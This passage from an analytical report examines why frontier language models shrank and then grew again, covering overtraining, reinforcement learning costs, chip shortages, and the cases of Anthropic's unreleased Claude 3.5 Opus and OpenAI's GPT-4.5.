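Developers often deliberately train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which is called overtraining. To work out how far to take this, Sardana and colleagues searched for the combination of parameters and text that minimises training and serving compute together at a given quality. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve two trillion tokens should train a 7-billion-parameter model for longer, which saves 17% of the total compute. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and ten trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which saves 28%. If demand is small compared with the training text, the Chinchilla rule is still about right.

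Training a small model on far more text is useful only if the model keeps improving. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters and found no point at which improvement stopped, though they tested the highest ratio, 10,000 tokens per parameter, only on the smallest. The models improved more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicted.

Meta adopted this approach early, citing lower running costs as a reason for the design of its first Llama models. The number of training tokens per parameter rose from about 140 for the first 7-billion-parameter Llama to about 290 for the Llama 2 model of the same size and nearly 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

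Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material such as examples of following instructions. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies that had seen more text were better. After it, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and 2% on general benchmarks. It also did no better than a copy that had seen half as much text.

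Their explanation is that a model becomes more fragile as pretraining goes on. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models and found that it did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighs the benefit of the extra pretraining.

It is unclear how much this matters for commercial models. The problem did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models, but those were trained on at most 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter, while it appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500. Llama 3 8B's ratio is between the two. The study also left reinforcement learning for later work.

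Developers have continued to overtrain since then. The recent figures in the following table come from Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models.

| Model | Year | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
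| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 520 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 2026 | 0.88 billion | 5 trillion | 5,700 |

In each family, the smallest model has the highest ratio of training tokens to parameters. The two DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so the benchmark of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't apply to them. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates that a model using about one-thirtieth of its parameters per token needs the least compute to train to a given performance at about 240 tokens per active parameter. If that is right, DeepSeek trained Pro on nearly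 three times as much text as would minimize training compute alone, and Flash on more than ten times as much.

The K2-Horizon team had trouble with the later training of its smallest model. When it applied its usual mathematics recipe, the model's attempts lost their variety, a failure known as entropy collapse, so the team had to alternate mathematics with programming. It also finished training with on-policy distillation from several teachers instead of ordinary fine-tuning. The team did not blame overtraining, but its experience is consistent with Springer and colleagues' finding that heavily pretrained small models are fragile.

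### Why reinforcement learning favours small models

The Chinchilla rule dates from a time when nearly all training was pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate attempts, which is inference. Each parameter update makes the old attempts out of date, so the model has to generate new ones.

Measurements differ, but generation always takes a large share of the computing. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), it took 49% of the time in each training step, or 58% when the model reasoned at length. *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at 70% of computing resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with 20 servers to generate attempts and 8 to update the model, and the 8 sat idle three-quarters of the time. It estimates that inference used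 about five times as much chip time as training, and about 14 times in another configuration.

The attempts in that project averaged about 14,600 tokens. By the serving formula, one such attempt takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above and 6 × 10^14 for the 20-billion-parameter one. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore give the smaller model three and a half times as much practice, an advantage that applies even if the model will never be sold.

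In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI explains why OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, which it had released six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning methods introduced around September 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training with the new methods performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and the old methods. These figures are rough and vary by benchmark. The new methods also needed a lot of trial and error, which is slower on a large model, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at programming.

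Epoch AI was unsure how much the cost of serving customers influenced OpenAI's decision to train a smaller model, since OpenAI could have trained a larger one and distilled it. A small flagship model may therefore mean that its developer has a larger, unreleased teacher, or only that reinforcement learning was cheaper on a small model.

A few months later, SemiAnalysis made a stronger claim. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote that OpenAI had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of improvement had come from later training alone. They cite no source for this, and OpenAI has not published which base models it used. They also wrote that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained a lot from larger pretraining runs over the same period.

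Long reasoning also makes small models attractive after release. Erdil pointed out in 2024 that a model used to be fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. When a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the customer sees, the developer pays to generate all eleven and the customer has to wait for them.

This advantage is limited because a weaker model may need to reason for longer. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro on reasoning tests when given a larger thinking budget, but does worse on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters, so Flash loses its cost advantage if it needs nearly four times as many tokens. Erdil expected the larger of two models to perform better once both had a generous inference budget, because a small model may lose track of a long text or miss complicated patterns.

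### Released models shrank, then grew again

Erdil estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion parameters, which would make it, like GPT-4o, much smaller than GPT-4. Both estimates are rough, but open models show the same trend. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall.

He gave four reasons. The first was the jump in demand after ChatGPT, which made overtraining and distillation worthwhile. The second was the switch to the Chinchilla rule, and the third was long reasoning. The fourth was synthetic data, which lets a developer spend more compute on producing each training token rather than on a larger model.

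Adopting the Chinchilla rule could shrink models only once, and Erdil doubted that demand would jump so sharply again. He therefore gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. That forecast is hard to score because the companies have not published the sizes. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum discussion, infers about 3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4 and 300 to 900 billion for GPT-5 from the memory of the servers each company probably used. If those guesses are right, Claude Opus 4 was larger than GPT-4 and GPT-5 was smaller.

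The sizes of open models are public. The table uses figures from DeepSeek and from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) provides the figures for Kimi K3, the largest open model when it came out in July 2026.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion |
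| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 33 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Total parameters grew twelvefold in about two years, while active parameters grew fivefold. Most of the computation in serving a model depends on its active parameters, so developers can add inactive ones with fairly little extra computation as long as the chips have enough memory to hold them.

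The chips now have much more memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard of 2023 and 2024, holds 640 gigabytes. GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion parameters would take 900 gigabytes even at four bits each, so a company would have to split the model across servers, which slows it down. Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, which companies began installing in quantity in 2025, holds 13,400 gigabytes. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the speed at which chips can read that memory to estimate the largest model a company could serve at a comfortable speed, which comes to about 1.3 trillion parameters in 2023 and 27 trillion in 2025. The post relies on many assumptions, but its dates match the years when released models shrank and then grew.

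A model that was too expensive to sell in 2024 might therefore be a reasonable product in 2026, though its developer might still prefer to sell a newer one. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI had fallen 13-fold over a year. If the price of a given level of ability falls that fast, then seven or eight months after the release of a model that costs five times as much to run as its rivals, an equally good model will sell for a fifth of the price.

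### When chips are scarce

A large model could be worth selling to the few customers who would pay for it, but the chips that serve them are unavailable for other work. Josh You, who estimated how many chips OpenAI would have needed for a 10^27 FLOP run, told Transformer that committing them to it for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, customers were already using 44% of OpenAI's compute.

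The shortage may be getting worse. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to serve a given model was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. It expected the price of the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Its demand estimates are very uncertain, and they do not show a shortage for every kind of inference. The Nvidia racks sold by the end of 2025 could have written about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, far more than the world was using, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of context, which are typical of agents working through large amounts of code. Software engineers alone might want between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity is tightest for long agent tasks, where customers have the most reason to want a large model.

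In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. A company short of chips has to compare the revenue per chip from a large model and a small one, and the small one serves many more people with the same chips.

Using the large model as a teacher avoids most of this cost. Suppose the large model has a trillion active parameters. Generating a trillion tokens of synthetic text would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than it takes to train the 20-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The developer does this only once. If it sold the large model instead and customers used a trillion tokens a day, it would need the same amount of compute every day, fifty times what the small model would need.

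A shortage of chips does not fully explain why a company would keep a model to itself, because the company could raise the price until demand matched supply. OpenAI's $200 subscription worked this way, and a release limited to a few customers could too. A shortage is a more convincing reason for a high price or a delay than for never selling a model that customers would pay a lot for. The companies have said little about how chip supply affects particular releases, so the argument depends mostly on outside estimates.

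## Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024

Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Opus in June 2024 and never released it. Observers still disagree about whether the model was a teacher, a disappointment or too expensive to sell. Most of the evidence is a few sentences from a research firm, anonymous sources and Anthropic's chief executive.

### The Opus that did not arrive

In March 2024 Anthropic released three Claude 3 models: the small and cheap Haiku, the mid-sized Sonnet and the large Opus. Amodei later said in an interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he wanted each new generation to shift the trade-off between intelligence and cost, so that the new mid-sized model would be smarter than the old large one.

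Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024. It ran twice as fast as Claude 3 Opus, cost a fifth as much and scored higher on a wide range of tests. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year.

In *Wayback Machine*, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2024) compared archived copies of Anthropic's list of models. On 8 October the page listed Claude 3.5 Opus as "Later this year", but on 22 October it didn't mention the model. Willison guessed that Anthropic had cancelled it or delayed it indefinitely.

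On the same day, Anthropic released an upgraded Sonnet at the old price and speed (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Both versions are named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are called the June Sonnet and the October Sonnet here. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*.

| | Claude 3 Opus | June Sonnet | October Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
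|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $75 | $15 | $15 | $4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 22.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% | 40.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 59.4% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 67.9% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 7.9% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 5.3% |

The October Sonnet improved most at programming, where even the new Haiku beat Claude 3 Opus for about a nineteenth of the price. A new Opus at the old Opus price would have cost five times as much as the October Sonnet, so it would have had to be worth that much more to customers.

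### Anthropic's explanation and Bloomberg's sources

When Bloomberg asked about the missing model in November, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had dropped the wording as a marketing decision, to show only models that were available and benchmarked (the story also ran on NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*). This explanation doesn't quite fit the archived page, which on 22 October still listed Claude 3.5 Haiku as coming later in the year. Haiku had published scores by then, but customers couldn't use it yet. The explanation also doesn't cover why Opus was unavailable.

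When asked whether Opus would still come out in 2024, the spokesperson pointed to the podcast interview, in which Amodei declined to give a date but said that "the plan is still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus". He also mentioned *Duke Nukem Forever*, a video game he remembered as 15 years late. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* treated the interview as confirmation of a delay. Amodei had listed steps that take time in any release, such as months of pretraining, further training that is hard to get right, and safety tests, but he did not say which was holding up Opus.

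Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic had run into difficulties with Claude 3.5 Opus. One of them said it performed better on evaluations than the older Opus, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and how much it cost to build and run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already outperformed Claude 3 Opus in June, so a new Opus could have beaten the older one and still been no better than Sonnet. If Bloomberg's sources are right that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, the company had a gap in size between its largest trained and released models in late 2024. Whether it also had a gap in capability depends on how the new Opus compared with Sonnet, and Bloomberg's source gave no scores.

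### SemiAnalysis's account

*Scaling Laws*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 11 December (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), gave a different account. It reported that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had performed well, improving as much as expected for its scale. Anthropic had then used Opus to write synthetic data and for reward modelling, which made the October Sonnet much better at about the same running cost. The article concluded that selling Opus as well made no economic sense.

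The article also describes how developers make synthetic data for programming. A model writes many solutions to a task, a program tests them, and the developer keeps only those that pass. Where the code can't be run, a second model judges it, and a better judge produces better data. This would explain why the October Sonnet improved most at programming. But tests can check any model's work, so Sonnet could have produced this data without Opus. Further training would produce the same pattern of scores with or without a larger teacher.

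SemiAnalysis sells its research to subscribers. Its article gives no source for these claims, named or anonymous, so readers can't tell whether they came from an Anthropic employee, an investor or the firm's own deduction. The two uses it names for the model are the standard uses of any strong model in later training, so a well-informed guess would have sounded much the same.

Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic also trained Sonnet on user data. In June, Anthropic had said that it did not train on what users submit unless they give explicit permission. Both statements can be true if enough users had agreed, but nothing in the article indicates that its writers looked into this.

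### Amodei's denial

Amodei responded to the rumours on 29 January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay mostly about limits on chip exports. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just drawn wide attention with a model whose final training run reportedly cost $6 million, and many people were comparing that figure with the billions that American companies spend. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He added that, contrary to some rumours, it was "not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

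He did not identify the rumours. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, recalled them as the idea that Sonnet was distilled from an unreleased Opus 3.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted the denial as ruling out the use of synthetic data from that model.

Amodei's denial is the only on-the-record statement about Sonnet's training from someone certain to know. "In any way" rules out a teacher that only graded answers as well as one that wrote text. For the June Sonnet, it also rules out Claude 3 Opus, a larger model that Anthropic was already selling in March 2024. If Amodei is right, a mid-sized model overtook a model that cost five times as much to use, and did so without learning anything from it. A small model's success is therefore poor evidence that a large model helped train it.

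SemiAnalysis's claim, however, was about the October Sonnet. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, between late January and late April 2024, but the October Sonnet came out only three months before the essay. Anthropic lists April 2024 as the knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, for both the June and October versions, and July for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic further trained the June Sonnet's pretrained model over the summer. Amodei's podcast answer complicates this a little, because he credited the new Sonnet's gains to pretraining as well as later training. In either case, some of the work on the October Sonnet almost certainly took place after the period he gave in the essay, and SemiAnalysis's claim concerns only that later work.

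The dates in Amodei's denial don't fit the October Sonnet, but its wording probably covers that version. He wrote "3.5 Sonnet" without specifying a version, and said in the same passage that Sonnet was still ahead of DeepSeek's model on many tests. In January 2025 readers would naturally have taken that to mean the October version, which was then on sale. He may have meant only the June version, since his subject was the cost of the main training run and he may not have been thinking about the upgrade. In that case his sentence was accurate but did not address the best-known rumour, though it appeared to dismiss it. The denial settles the question for the June Sonnet and is good but not conclusive evidence for the October one. It does not mention Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model with more recent training text.

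Sonnet's low training cost doesn't help decide whether it had a teacher. Two days after the essay, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars in *DeepSeek Debates*, and pointed out that such figures leave out experiments, data and staff. The figures would leave out the cost of training a teacher too, just as figures for Sonnet's training compute would leave out the teacher's compute.

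Another remark in the same essay may bear more directly on Opus. Amodei wrote that companies own far more chips than their best-known models needed because they use the extra ones for research and, at times, for training bigger models that they haven't finished or that "needed more than one try to get right". He was writing about DeepSeek and American companies in general and did not name Opus, but he wrote this seven months after promising Opus, which had still not appeared. He mentioned only unfinished or repeated training, not finished models that companies keep as teachers.

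### Three explanations and the later Opus models

Anthropic's mid-sized models improved quickly without becoming more expensive, as would be expected if Opus 3.5 was a good model that Anthropic kept back as a teacher. The next one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed in February 2025. On 2 March, Willison (2025) relayed Anthropic's statement that this model, too, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and had used less than 10^26 FLOP. But rapid progress in Sonnet would be expected whether or not Opus was teaching it, because reinforcement learning was producing cheap gains across the industry at the time. Amodei wrote in January that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge improvements. The denial counts against the idea that Opus was the teacher. A narrower possibility remains, that Opus 3.5 helped with the October upgrade, with Haiku or with some later model.

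Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, but it did release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This is what would be expected if the training run had disappointed the company and it had tried again and released the result under a new name. The note posted in March also relayed Anthropic's statement that future models would be much bigger. Bloomberg's source and Amodei's remark about repeated tries both fit this explanation.

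The performance that Opus needed to avoid disappointing also rose while Anthropic worked on it. In his essay, Amodei illustrated scaling laws with made-up figures in which a model that costs $10 million solves 40% of coding tasks and one that costs $100 million solves 60%. At that rate of 20 points per tenfold increase in spending, the 15.6 points that the October Sonnet gained on SWE-bench Verified are worth about a sixfold increase in training cost. The figures don't refer to that test, but they illustrate how a summer of further training on the smaller model could erase most of the lead expected of a larger one.

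The cost of serving Opus 3.5 could have been enough to stop its release even if the model was good. Anthropic might then have sold it at a high price or released it once serving became cheaper, but it did neither. Some customers would pay for a large model, since Anthropic was still offering Claude 3 Opus at $75 per million output tokens. Understanding AI argued at the time that a dramatically better model would have found buyers. Cost can therefore explain why Anthropic withheld a model somewhat better than Sonnet, but not one that was far better.

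The later Opus models suggest that any cost problem was temporary. An outsider's estimate from 2026, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, assumes 3 trillion parameters, the same as the guess for Claude Opus 4 above, with 650 billion active. It estimates that serving such a model costs $0.21 to $0.29 per million tokens in typical use and that customers pay $1.20 to $1.90 on average, for a gross margin of more than 80%. By then, Anthropic's list price for input tokens had fallen to $5 per million, a third of what it charged for Claude 3 Opus. If these guesses are roughly right, a very large model had become profitable within two years of Opus 3.5's disappearance.

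The same estimate assumes that Opus 4.8 shares its pretraining with Opus 4, which would mean Anthropic kept improving one large pretrained model for about a year. If Opus 3.5 had been as good as SemiAnalysis reported, Anthropic could have done the same with it and sold an upgraded version when serving costs fell. There is no public sign that it did, though Anthropic has not said whether Opus 4 reused anything from Opus 3.5. This is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what Bloomberg's source said. Most likely, Opus 3.5 was better than Claude 3 Opus but not good enough to justify its price beside a rapidly improving Sonnet.

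Anthropic later succeeded with large models. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) credits Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, with helping the company regain the lead on some programming and agent tests. Cheaper Claude models also continued to compete with more expensive ones. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on a broad index of ability in 2026, one point above the more expensive Claude Fable 5. Whatever problems Opus 3.5 had, they did not show that larger models were no longer worth building. Outsiders never got to test Opus 3.5, but they could test OpenAI's Orion, which had drawn similar complaints from Bloomberg's sources, once OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5.

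## OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. Less than seven weeks later, it announced that developers would lose access to the model. GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had released, and it was very expensive to use. Because it was on sale for a while, outsiders can check what journalists and analysts wrote about it before its release.

### From Orion to a research preview

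In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, The Information's sources said Orion was better at language tasks but not consistently better at programming. A Bloomberg article republished by NDTV reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training in September, and that Orion had done poorly on coding questions it hadn't trained on. Two people blamed this partly on a shortage of code to train it on. One person expected no release before early 2025.

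These reports proved largely accurate. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in late February, and programming was one of its weak points. Bloomberg's claims about Claude 3.5 Opus came from the same article, which makes them slightly more credible, although the sources were probably different people.

*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. The company apparently chose a smaller number because the model did not improve enough across the board.

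OpenAI called the release a research preview and offered it first to developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month. Altman wrote in a post quoted by Quartz that other subscribers had to wait because the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models. He also warned that the model would not "crush benchmarks". Kahn noticed that OpenAI's technical paper at first described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" and that the company deleted the line within hours.

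### How large it was

OpenAI called GPT‑4.5 "our largest and best model for chat yet" in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), and credited more compute and data and improved design and training methods. The company declined to give the model's size or training compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025).

According to the online notes *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, later said that no single cluster of chips had enough compute for the training run, so OpenAI had to spread it over several. He described the aim as "another 10x jump", which outsiders generally take to mean ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute.

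Under the Chinchilla rule, using ten times GPT-4's compute would mean increasing parameters and training text by the square root of ten each, or about 3.2 times. Starting from the outside estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, that gives about 5.7 trillion for GPT-4.5. Kahn reports outside guesses of 4 to 5 trillion. The people guessing may have reasoned in the same way, so these figures don't independently confirm one another.

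### What it cost to use

The GPT-4.5 prices come from OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. The GPT-4o prices follow from Kahn's statement that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much. GPT-4.1 is the model OpenAI offered as a replacement for GPT-4.5 in April 2025. The last row is for a request with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, such as a question about a few pages of text.

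| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $75 | $2.50 | $2 |
| Output, per million tokens | $150 | $10 | $8 |
| Example request | 30 cents | 1.25 cents | 1 cent |

OpenAI said the price reflected the cost of running GPT-4.5. At launch, it warned that it might not keep the model available to developers because it had to balance serving current models against building new ones.

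### Gains over GPT-4o, and why they looked small

OpenAI published these scores at launch. o3-mini is a small reasoning model that the company had released a few weeks earlier.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
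| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Multilingual MMLU (academic knowledge) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test and quadrupled GPT-4o's score in mathematics. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers on 57 to 63% of queries, depending on the category. These gains might have looked impressive a year earlier, but o3-mini, a small model, had already scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 in mathematics.

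OpenAI had trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of working before it answered, which helps most on problems with several steps and a checkable answer, such as contest mathematics and software repairs. GPT-4.5 answered straight away. Comparing it with GPT-4o therefore gives a better idea of what more pretraining achieved, while comparing it with o3-mini mostly shows how much reasoning training helped. Outsiders never saw a version of GPT-4.5 with the same reasoning training, which they would have needed to learn what the two methods could do together.

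The ranking was different on tests that depend on knowledge. o3-mini answered only 15% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, a quarter of GPT-4.5's score. This fits the finding that rare facts are what small models most often lack, even when they have learned from a larger model. GPT-4.5 also did well on SWE-Lancer, a test made up of paid freelance programming jobs. In a later OpenAI comparison, it completed work worth $186,000, compared with $160,000 for the reasoning model o1 and $90,000 for o3-mini.

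The programming gap in the table is also less certain. OpenAI marked the SWE-bench figures as its best internal results. In April it published 49.3% for o3-mini at the same reasoning setting, while GPT-4.5's score stayed at 38.0%. That cut o3-mini's lead from 23 points to 11.

Even so, GPT-4.5 compared badly with rivals on programming. Anthropic had reported 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified for the October Sonnet, a mid-sized model that cost a tenth as much per output token. Companies run this test with different tools, so a gap of a few points means little, but GPT-4.5 was 11 points behind, which made its higher price hard to justify. In Transformer, Josh You says he believes OpenAI itself judged GPT-4.5 worse than that Sonnet at coding and saw this as "a big disaster".

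GPT-4.5 was a disappointing product, but its test scores may still be consistent with scaling laws. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, uses Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how test scores rise with pretraining compute. Assuming that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, it finds that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the trend predicts, or better. This comparison probably overstates how much GPT-4.5 gained from compute, because some of the gain probably came from better training methods. Meta released the Llama models within eight months of one another, so they share roughly the same methods, whereas OpenAI had two years to improve its methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

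### Withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model for developers, and announced that it would end their access to GPT-4.5 on 14 July. It explained in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that the new model offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities" at much lower cost and with less delay.

The published scores support that wording, including "many". GPT-4.1 led by 54.6% to 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified and by 48.1% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4.5 stayed ahead on graduate-level science, by 69.5% to 66.3%, and on OpenAI's hard instruction-following test, by 54.0% to 49.1%. Developers would have paid about 30 times as much to use GPT-4.5 for those leads of three to five points.

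The other reason for withdrawing GPT-4.5 was to free up GPUs. In Latent Space's interview *GPT 4.1* (2025), the hosts mentioned that OpenAI staff had given this explanation. Michelle Pokrass, who leads a research team at OpenAI, agreed that the company could reclaim compute as developers moved to GPT-4.1.

ChatGPT subscribers kept access for much longer. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 26 June 2026, sixteen months after launch.

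### Whether GPT-4.5 taught later models

GPT-4.5 would have been a natural teacher, since OpenAI had already paid to train it. In December 2024, Understanding AI read SemiAnalysis as hinting that OpenAI was already using the model, code-named Orion, to write training data for smaller models and judge their answers. SemiAnalysis gave no source for this, which is also a weakness of its account of Opus 3.5.

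In the Latent Space interview, OpenAI came closest to confirming that it had distilled GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.5, but Pokrass did not answer the question directly. She said that OpenAI was always using various techniques, that distillation was especially useful for small models, and that "we've kind of pulled out some of the things" that made GPT-4.5 good, such as how well it follows instructions. Her answer is compatible with training GPT-4.1 on GPT-4.5's outputs, but also with reusing the human feedback or training methods behind GPT-4.5.

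OpenAI has been clearer about using smaller models as teachers for GPT-4.5. At launch it said it had developed techniques for training larger models with data derived from smaller ones, and had used them to make GPT-4.5 easier to steer and more natural in conversation. The Information had reported in 2024 that OpenAI planned to use Strawberry, the project that became o1, to generate training data for Orion.

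At the GPT-5 launch event in August 2025, broadcast as The Sun's *LIVE* (2025), an OpenAI researcher said the company had taught the new model with a "synthetic curriculum" on complex topics written by o3, a reasoning model already on sale. He did not mention GPT-4.5, which doesn't rule out a smaller role for it, but there is no firm evidence that GPT-4.5 taught any later model.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute

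Earlier full generations of GPT each used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 broke this pattern and used less than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling later training costs another $4 million. Epoch AI thinks that after the reasoning methods of late 2024, tripling later training improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining.

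That explains why OpenAI would spend more on later training, but not why it didn't do this with GPT-4.5. Besides the slow trial and error on a large model and the pressure from Anthropic, Epoch AI points to the limited supply of good training tasks, which take time to design. It thinks OpenAI did as much reinforcement learning as it could on a smaller model and released the result in August.

Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5, not counting experiments, but doesn't have exact figures. It estimates that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at roughly $500 million. Epoch AI still thinks GPT-5 took more compute once experiments are included. It bases this on OpenAI's total spending on research compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's reading of figures from The Information.

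The ranking also depends on whether a teacher's compute counts towards its student's total. If GPT-4.5 did generate some of GPT-5's training data and its compute were counted this way, GPT-5 would by definition have used more compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers were increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of spending on reinforcement learning would grow to $20 million in four months and $200 million in eight, as much as the pretraining budget in the example above. Further increases would then be expensive, and larger pretraining runs would become attractive again. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it noted that a shortage of good text or training tasks could prevent this.

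### The claim that OpenAI kept reusing GPT-4o

Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. This goes further than Epoch AI's estimate, which would also hold if OpenAI had pretrained a new model of modest size.

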